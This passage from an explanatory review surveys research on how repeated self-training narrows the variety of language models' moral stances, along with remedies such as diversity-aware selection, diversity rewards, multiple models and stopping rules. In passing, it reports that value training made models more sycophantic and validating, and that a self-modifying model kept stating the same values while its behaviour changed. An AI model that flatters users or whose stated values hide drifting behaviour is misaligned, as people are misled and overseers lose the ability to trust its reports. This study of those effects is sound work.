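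The growth in hedging is the most relevant change for values, because a stance classifier may rate a model's advice as more neutral when the model adds "perhaps" and "some argue" but still recommends the same thing. Local variety also rose in Srivastava's experiment, where 100-word passages came to contain a greater share of distinct words even as the total vocabulary shrank by 43%. Similarly, each answer about the theft could mention more considerations while the answers as a group became more alike.

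*Break Step* (2026) reports that a self-training loop loses vocabulary faster if it replays the same random numbers in every generation. An experiment on values would need new random seeds for each generation, or researchers might mistake this effect for narrowing.

### Sameness within and between models

Models can give similar answers without any repeated self-training. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, then compared the answers using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page,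 word for word.

In the paper's best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this interpretation. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. When they instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But people have compared time to a river for centuries, and nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same request would be.

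They also counted the comparisons in 750 new metaphors about time. A river appeared in 81% of them, and many other images appeared less often. The effective number of images was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when they left out answers that offered several metaphors or none. Researchers face the same choice about what to count when they measure stances. Counting every option an answer mentions measures something close to Overton pluralism, while counting only what it recommends shows whether the model ever gives different advice.

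Some of the missing variety came back when the researchers changed the prompt. Asking for startling imagery, for instance, cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. So if a stance disappears from a model's ordinary answers after several rounds of retraining, researchers should try other prompts before concluding that training has erased it.

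Neither study measures values, but one result from Jiang, Chai and colleagues matters for the choice of a judge. They had 25 people rate each of a set of answers and found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well where the raters disagreed with one another. Raters are likely to disagree about contested dilemmas.

### When training sets a model's stances

Two studies measure values directly, although neither involves a self-training loop. Bhatia and colleagues tracked stances throughout post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it happened early in SFT. In the small Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca data barely changed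 that probability but raised support for immigration by 0.15. A loop that uses SFT could therefore shift stances early in a round, so testing only after several rounds might miss when the shift happened.

In preference training, the direction of the shifts depended on the method. On abortion, DPO reduced neutral answers by 0.13 and increased support and opposition by about the same amount. With the same data, SimPO, a similar method without a reference model, moved 0.10 from neutral almost entirely to support. If the model was mostly neutral beforehand, DPO would have made its stances more varied without favouring a side. The shifts are small, though, and one topic isn't enough to establish a general difference between the methods.

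Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They chose OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then built datasets in which between 0% and 100% of the examples gave the first group's answer. Three open base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, learned from these through SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. The researchers scored each model by

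agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

and called it amplification when this score was further from one half than the data were, on the same side.

All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered with different wording. Sequences that ended with GRPO amplified it least. The researchers also found amplification when they used the models' full answer probabilities, so it was not just a result of counting only the most likely answer.

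The experiments with GPT-2's political articles left open whether ordinary fine-tuning can exaggerate a leaning without a judge. In this experiment it did, so a copying loop could drift toward the majority even if the developer sampled its answers perfectly. However, the models' leanings shifted less on questions that the training data did not cover, which is closer to the case of a loop with new dilemmas each round. The leanings also levelled off when one group's share went beyond about 70%. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture in the data.

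Liu, Xu and colleagues then tried to remove a preference. A second round of SFT, on a roughly balanced dataset, returned the Llama model to equal agreement with both parties, whatever its earlier leaning. DPO on balanced data barely changed the leaning, and a model with an extreme preference needed data in which the opposing view had a clear majority. A developer who discovers narrowing late may therefore find it easier to reverse with SFT than with DPO.

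Student models picked up preferences from teacher models even when the students' training data contained no explicit opinion questions, so removing every moral dilemma from a loop's data might not stop it from passing on a leaning. The researchers also tried to change the models' answers with an "override" while they were answering. This succeeded 58% of the time for models that had been neutral at both of two training stages, but only 2% for those that had leaned Republican at both. The researchers treat resistance to such interventions as stability, but it would be a loss of steerable pluralism if a user made a legitimate request for another perspective.

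The agreement score measures which way a model's answers lean, not how much they vary. A model can get a balanced score while giving only one answer to each question, as with the till and the library book.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces variety through 13 versions of the Olmo 3 model family on 15 tasks. The same training methods reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. That agrees with both studies of values, although this paper measured variety in outputs rather than stances.

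### Studies that come close to both

An experiment on narrowing in social loops would need to retrain a model over many rounds and measure the variety of its stances after each round. The studies below either do one of these things or come close to doing both.

| Study | Repeated rounds? | Measures values? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | yes | no, variety of solutions |
| Liu, on restructured language | yes | no, grammar and vocabulary |
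| Srivastava | yes | no, vocabulary |
| Jiang, Chai and colleagues | no | no, similarity of answers |
| Bhatia and colleagues | no, one pass through post-training | yes, stances in open answers |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | no, up to three stages on prepared data | yes, leanings in survey answers |
| *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* | two steps | partly, ratings of scientific papers |
| *When LLMs Modify Themselves* | yes, but only prompts change | yes, stated values |

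*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) comes close to measuring variety in values because a rating is a judgment on which people can disagree. The researchers trained models to review scientific papers, partly on reviews that earlier models had written. Models whose predecessors had already trained on synthetic reviews became more uniform in their judgments when they trained on more of them. Without new synthetic reviews, their reviews were about as varied as those of models whose predecessors had not trained on any. This suggests that one round of training on synthetic reviews can worsen the effect of the next, but two rounds are too few to show where the process leads.

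In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own instructions over many iterations. The researchers classified the values in the first and last prompts of 54 runs. Three values appeared in most runs of every model, and the stated values changed little. However, the models' weights never changed, and a model can keep stating a value while behaving differently. GPT-4o kept describing its values in the same words through more than 100 iterations, even though a blind judge could no longer distinguish its changes.

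The GPT-2 models retrained on their own political articles are another near match, but they received no social feedback. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated retraining under several competing preferences, but the analysis is mathematical. No study found so far combines many rounds of social feedback with a count of stances.

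### Whether narrowing is a fault

Alignment training is meant to cause some narrowing. Suppose that when people ask how to stop a dog from barking, a model recommends hitting it in 5% of its answers. Training that removes this advice lowers the effective number of stances from 1.22 to 1, and few people would object to that loss.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train open models on one of 15 values at a time, such as empathy, honesty or, for comparison, deception. Training on positive values made the models safer, which is a reason to welcome convergence on those values. But every value also made the models more validating and sycophantic, and training on one value changed how often others appeared. A model can therefore pick up unintended tendencies while converging on a value that everyone approves of.

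Pluralists object when training settles a dispute between reasonable people. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) warns that training on aggregated preferences may encode a consensus value system, even though different organisations need models that follow their own policies. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that some human values can't be reduced to a common measure, so a system should represent conflicting moral frameworks instead of eliminating the disagreement between them. By this standard, it is illegitimate for a training loop to end with the model telling every user that they should report the friend.

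One reply is that random variation is a poor way to respect disagreement. If two people describe the same theft and the model tells one to report it and the other to keep quiet, the difference is due to chance, not to their circumstances or values. A single answer that explains both options would treat them more fairly. This is a good argument for Overton pluralism over distributional pluralism, but it doesn't justify always recommending one side.

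Scale makes the pluralist objection stronger. A person who always advises reporting does little harm to public debate, because the next person may advise something else, but a widely used model with the same habit gives that advice to millions of people. Other models could restore some of the variety, though less if they all tend to give the same advice. The evidence on similarity between models suggests that they might, but it concerns metaphors and mottos more than moral advice.

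Pluralists also need limits on which views a model expresses. Overton pluralism has a limit built in because it covers only reasonable answers, but distributional pluralism has none. If 5% of a population approves of hitting dogs, a model that matched the population perfectly would endorse it in 5% of its answers on the subject. So even a developer who wants to match public opinion has to decide which questions are open to dispute.

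A retraining loop selects answers only by the judge's preferences, so the same selection that removes cruelty can also remove a minority view about loyalty to friends. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by preparing one list of settled questions and one of contested questions, then reporting the effective number of stances for each. People with different views should draw up these lists before the first round. If the retrained model drew them up later, it might classify a dispute as settled because it had already stopped giving one of the answers.

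## Changes to the loop that keep variety

After a developer decides which disagreements to protect, the easiest changes to make are to the retraining itself. A fixed reference model limits how far the model can move over all the rounds combined, although a model that judges itself can overcome that limit when β is low. Restarting from the initial weights mostly stopped planted traits from growing, but it doesn't restore answers that have disappeared from the data. Retaining human data keeps a stance in the training data if some of the people who wrote that data took the stance.

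Other remedies change which answers enter training, how many models take part or who judges. Researchers have tested them on mathematics, pictures and general text but have not counted stances, so it is unclear whether methods that protect varied solutions or wording would also protect a minority view about the theft.

### Selecting answers that differ

*DIVE* changes how a mathematics loop selects the answers used for training. For each problem, it pools the model's answers from every round so far, separates the correct from the incorrect and removes extreme outliers. It then builds a set from each group, repeatedly adding the answer that makes the set most varied. DPO trains the model on up to five pairs of these answers per problem. The researchers added the outlier filter because selecting only for variety could lower accuracy, probably by letting in poor answers.

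*DIVE* ran six rounds on Mistral-7B with two sets of problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (harder). Variety fell from round to round in the plain loop but held steady or rose with *DIVE*, so the gap widened. The table compares the best round of each loop, with 50 answers per problem. Both variety measures cover only correct answers, and higher means more varied.

| | Plain loop | *DIVE* |
| --- | --- | --- |
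| GSM8K, variety of phrases | 0.309 | 0.448 |
| GSM8K, variety of meaning | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| MATH, variety of phrases | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| MATH, variety of meaning | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| MATH, accuracy | 18.6% | 19.4% |

The added variety didn't lower accuracy, but it didn't help the model solve more problems either. On MATH, at least one of 50 attempts was right for 58.6% of problems with *DIVE* and 60.6% without it.

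Reusing old answers also saves computation. If the model writes ten answers per problem in each of six rounds, the pool grows to 60. Building pools of the same sizes from new answers alone would take 210 answers per problem, and those pools led to less variety in the researchers' comparison. Variety lost in early rounds seems hard to recover by sampling more later.

*DIVE* would need changes before it could protect stances. It selects for variety separately among correct and incorrect answers, and in the theft dilemma the neighbours' ratings would have to replace the check for correctness. If the neighbours reject every answer that advises talking to the friend, more variety among the accepted and the rejected answers won't save that stance. The pool of old answers could even speed up its loss by supplying more such answers to reject, as Temporal Self-Rewarding might. The outlier filter might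 also remove an unusual stance, such as secretly replacing the money.

A developer could instead sort the candidates by stance, let the neighbours pick the best-written answer within each group, and keep the groups in their original proportions. The neighbours would then influence quality but not the 70–30 split. The developer would need a reliable stance classifier and would have to decide which stances to protect. Nobody seems to have tried this in a social loop.

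### Rewarding difference

A developer can also build variety into the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier trained on human annotations decides which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the fraction of the other seven that differ from it. The reward is

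quality × diversity

where a separate reward model supplies the quality score. A version of GRPO then trains the model on this reward.

With two stances, this rule can stop the more common one from displacing the other. Suppose the judge gives "report" a quality of 0.9 and "talk to the friend" 0.6, and the classifier treats each stance as one meaning. When 70% of the answers advise reporting, "report" gets an average reward of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and "talk to the friend" gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Training therefore favours the less common answer until the rewards are equal, when 60% of the answers advise reporting. If quality were the only reward, "report" would keep becoming more common.

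This reward can also make bad advice more common. A stance with a quality of 0.1, competing against one with 0.9, would settle at a 10% share. If a model recommended hitting a barking dog in 5% of its answers and the judge scored that advice 0.1 instead of zero, its share would grow.

Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On a test that counts answers with distinct meanings, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.95, 2.31 and 4.26. The smaller model's answers also improved in quality, with its win rate on a standard test rising from 31.9% before training to 48.7% with GRPO and 55.2% with DARLING. DARLING's extra computation comes mainly from the classifier, which compares up to 28 pairs of answers per prompt.

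A simpler alternative gives extra reward to answers the model was unlikely to write. The smaller model averaged only 3.53 distinct answers after that training. This makes sense, since an answer can be unlikely just because of its wording.

Whether DARLING would preserve variety in stances or only in phrasing depends on what the classifier counts as different. When a user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, so the recommendations themselves became more varied. But the researchers also describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons.

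In the theft dilemma, one answer might advise reporting because the owner is losing money, and another because the friend needs help. If the classifier counts these as different, a model could get the highest diversity score while always advising the user to report. The judge's preference between stances would then decide the outcome as before. A developer who wants to preserve a variety of stances should train the classifier to compare only what the answers recommend.

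### More than one model

A developer can also spread the variety over several models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part, then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, gave every copy an equal share to train on, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

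A single model did best if the loop ended within two or three rounds. Over all ten rounds, using four models gave the lowest average perplexity on real text, and the best number of models kept rising when the researchers extended the loop to 20 rounds. With models of about 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, using 16 models worked best over ten rounds.

Part of this advantage may come from dividing a fixed amount of data among the models. With 16 models, each trains on a sixteenth of the text, so it also learns less from the bad text of later rounds. But in a further experiment where every model had the same data at the start, OPT paired with GPT-2 did better than two copies of either. Adding more models of the same kind didn't prevent collapse. Differences between the models therefore seem to help, apart from any effect of dividing the data.

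These results concern predicting Wikipedia text, not values. Hodel and West measure diversity by applying the formula for the effective number of stances to models instead of answers. By this measure, 16 equally weighted models count as 16 however similar they are, even if all of them advise reporting the friend. The spread of the models' perplexity scores on the original passages also shrank over the rounds in every group, including the largest.

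Sharing data can itself make models alike. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed networks of models that train on human data and on each other's output. For a network with symmetric links that has settled down, they prove that

variance between models ≤ variance between their human data / (1 + λμ)²

Here λ is the weight of synthetic data relative to human data. The number μ measures how tightly the network is connected. It is 1 if every model learns equally from all the models, and close to 0 if groups of models exchange very little. The bound assumes that each model reproduces its training mixture exactly.

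With equal weights of human and synthetic data, full sharing leaves at most a quarter of the original variance. If two models take only 5% of their synthetic data from each other, up to 83% can remain. When Wei and colleagues trained four image generators on different sets of pictures, denser links and more synthetic data generally reduced the differences between the models, as the theory predicts. A developer who wants several models to keep different stances should therefore limit how much data they exchange and give each its own human data.

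In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model on separate data. They used three copies to write solutions to mathematics problems and three more to criticise and revise them. After the copies debated, they took the majority answer and trained each writer only on its own solutions that reached that answer. Small differences between the copies could then grow into different habits.

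Over five rounds on MATH, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with separate copies of Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% with separate copies of Mistral. A single model trained on the debates peaked after one round and then declined. Its answers also became much more alike, while those of the separate copies stayed about as varied or became more varied.

The majority vote would reduce variety in conclusions about moral dilemmas. In mathematics, it removes probable errors and leaves different routes to the same answer. But suppose three copies each advise reporting in 70% of their answers to a dilemma, and each trains only on its answers that match the majority of the three. About 81% of the kept answers would then advise reporting. The copies might keep arguing in different ways while their conclusions converged. To prevent this, the loop would have to give each copy its own judge or drop the vote.

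Having one model play neighbours with different personalities takes less compute than training separate models, but it protects variety less well. In simulated debates, such characters tended to drift toward the underlying model's own view. If the model in training plays the neighbours, each round also changes the weights they all share, so training on "report" answers can make even the lenient neighbour stricter. Separately trained models avoid this because training one doesn't change the others' weights.

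Subramaniam and colleagues ran a rough test of this difference with LLaMA-3. Agents given separate identities in their prompts scored 50.8% on MATH, about the same as the 51.6% from an ordinary debate, while separately trained copies scored 57.4%. The identities were only labels such as "GEN1" with a short job description, so richer personalities might do better. The test also measured accuracy rather than variety.

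Separate models take a lot of memory and computation. The experiments needed between 120 and 240 GB of GPU memory, and every copy has to run when the system answers a question. The researchers suggest training one model to imitate the whole debate, which would reduce both. For values, that could remove the variety that separate models preserve, because the single model might learn only the conclusion that usually wins. A developer who kept the models separate would still have to decide which one answers each user.

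### Judges from outside the loop

An outside judge stops a model from rewarding its own leaning. But when several models are in the loop, more outside judgment can make a model worse by the judge's own standard. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on human data, synthetic data and answers people selected. Some of a model's synthetic data, including the selected answers, can come from the other model.

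Their theory first requires enough human data in every round for the pair to settle down. Adding selected answers then reliably helps a model under two conditions:

- Training on the selected answers moves the model in nearly the same direction as its users' preferences.
- The other model's influence is weak enough not to distort that movement.

When the models influence each other strongly, more selection can make the model worse even if the two directions roughly agree. In one worked example, their agreement is 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and more selection still makes the model worse. The theorem would guarantee an improvement in this example only if the agreement were about 0.997 or higher.

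The researchers also trained two image generators, one for users who prefer warm colours and one for users who prefer cool colours. A formula based on hue stood in for the users. The researchers raised the share of selected pictures in the first generator's training data from 50% to 60%. This brought its pictures closer to its users' taste when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator, but moved them further away in a setting where that share was larger.

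Suppose a developer trains one model for shop owners and another for shop workers, each with its own panel of raters. If the models train heavily on each other's approved answers, extra ratings from owners could make the owners' model suit them less. Using each panel's choices to train only its own model should avoid this, and would also limit the exchange that makes the models alike. It wouldn't keep variety within either model, though, because when a panel's raters agree, repeated selection leaves only the stance they prefer.

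A single model can keep variety only if its raters disagree and the developer doesn't average their views away. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the theory of curated loops to raters with different preferences in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They prove that such loops converge under certain conditions, with or without data from a fixed reference source, but convergence alone doesn't tell us whether a minority stance survives.

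In a simple version of such a loop, whether the minority answer survives depends on how many answers each rater sees. Suppose 60% of raters always choose "report" when they can, 40% always choose "talk to the friend", and the model learns to reproduce their choices. If each rater sees two answers, "report" wins most of the mixed pairs and eventually takes over. If each sees ten, raters in the minority can nearly always find their preferred answer, and the split settles close to 60–40. The minority answer is less protected when preferences are milder. If raters chose their preferred answer in only 62% of comparisons, "report" would rise to about 91% even if each rater saw a very large number of answers.

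Showing each rater more answers is slightly more expensive with simulated neighbours and considerably more expensive with people. The developer also needs raters who really differ from one another, and a single model playing all of them may not provide that variety.

### What to track and when to stop

In *DIVE*'s experiments, accuracy usually peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds, but the plain loop's variety was already falling by then. Developers who track only quality may therefore miss the loss of variety. They need a separate test of the model's stances and should never train on it.

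Such a test might contain 200 contested dilemmas and a shorter list of settled questions. After every round, the model answers each dilemma 50 times at a fixed temperature, in a new conversation each time. That makes 10,000 answers per round, fewer than the loop itself generates if it uses several thousand dilemmas with ten candidates each. The same classifier labels the stances in every round, with separate labels for "both" and for refusals.

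The developer should check variety on individual dilemmas as well as the average. In the mathematics loop, the variety of correct answers fell by 43.8% on the easiest problems but only 19.7% on the hardest. Answers might likewise narrow first on dilemmas where the judge already approves of most of them. The developer could also ask the model to argue for the less common stance, to check that it still can.

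The training data give an earlier warning at little extra cost:

| Reading in each round | What it may mean | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few dilemmas have candidates with more than one stance | The judge has little left to choose between | Add answers from the initial model |
| Candidates differ, but the judge nearly always prefers the same stance | The judge is driving the change | Change the judge, or select within each stance |
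| The model's stances shift although the judge shows no preference between them | Sampling or retraining may be the cause | Check the temperature, and run a control with random choices |

A developer with several models should also compare them with each other. Hodel and West propose tracking similarity between models as an early warning of collapse that ordinary benchmarks may miss. For stances, the developer could adapt a measure from Subramaniam and colleagues, the average share of models that disagree with the majority answer. But more disagreement isn't always good. The image generators that Wei and colleagues retrained in isolation stayed different from each other partly because they had become unstable, so the developer should check the quality of the answers whenever they measure variety.

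A stopping rule should end retraining while a new judge would still find the minority stance among the candidates. With ten candidates per dilemma, a stance that makes up 7% of candidates appears in only about half of the dilemmas.

A developer could track the second most common stance in every contested dilemma where it starts with at least 20% of the answers, and stop the loop once that stance has fallen to three or fewer of the 50 answers in a tenth of those dilemmas. If the stance's true share were still 20%, a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time in any one dilemma. Nobody has tested these thresholds, and a cautious developer might pause sooner, for example after two consecutive falls larger than the variation between repeated tests of the initial model.

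Settled questions need an upper limit on variety, especially if the loop rewards difference. If the model begins to recommend hitting dogs more often, the developer should stop even though the model's effective number of stances has gone up. Whichever limit is crossed, it is probably better to return to the last good checkpoint and change the loop from there than to continue and hope that the lost answers come back.
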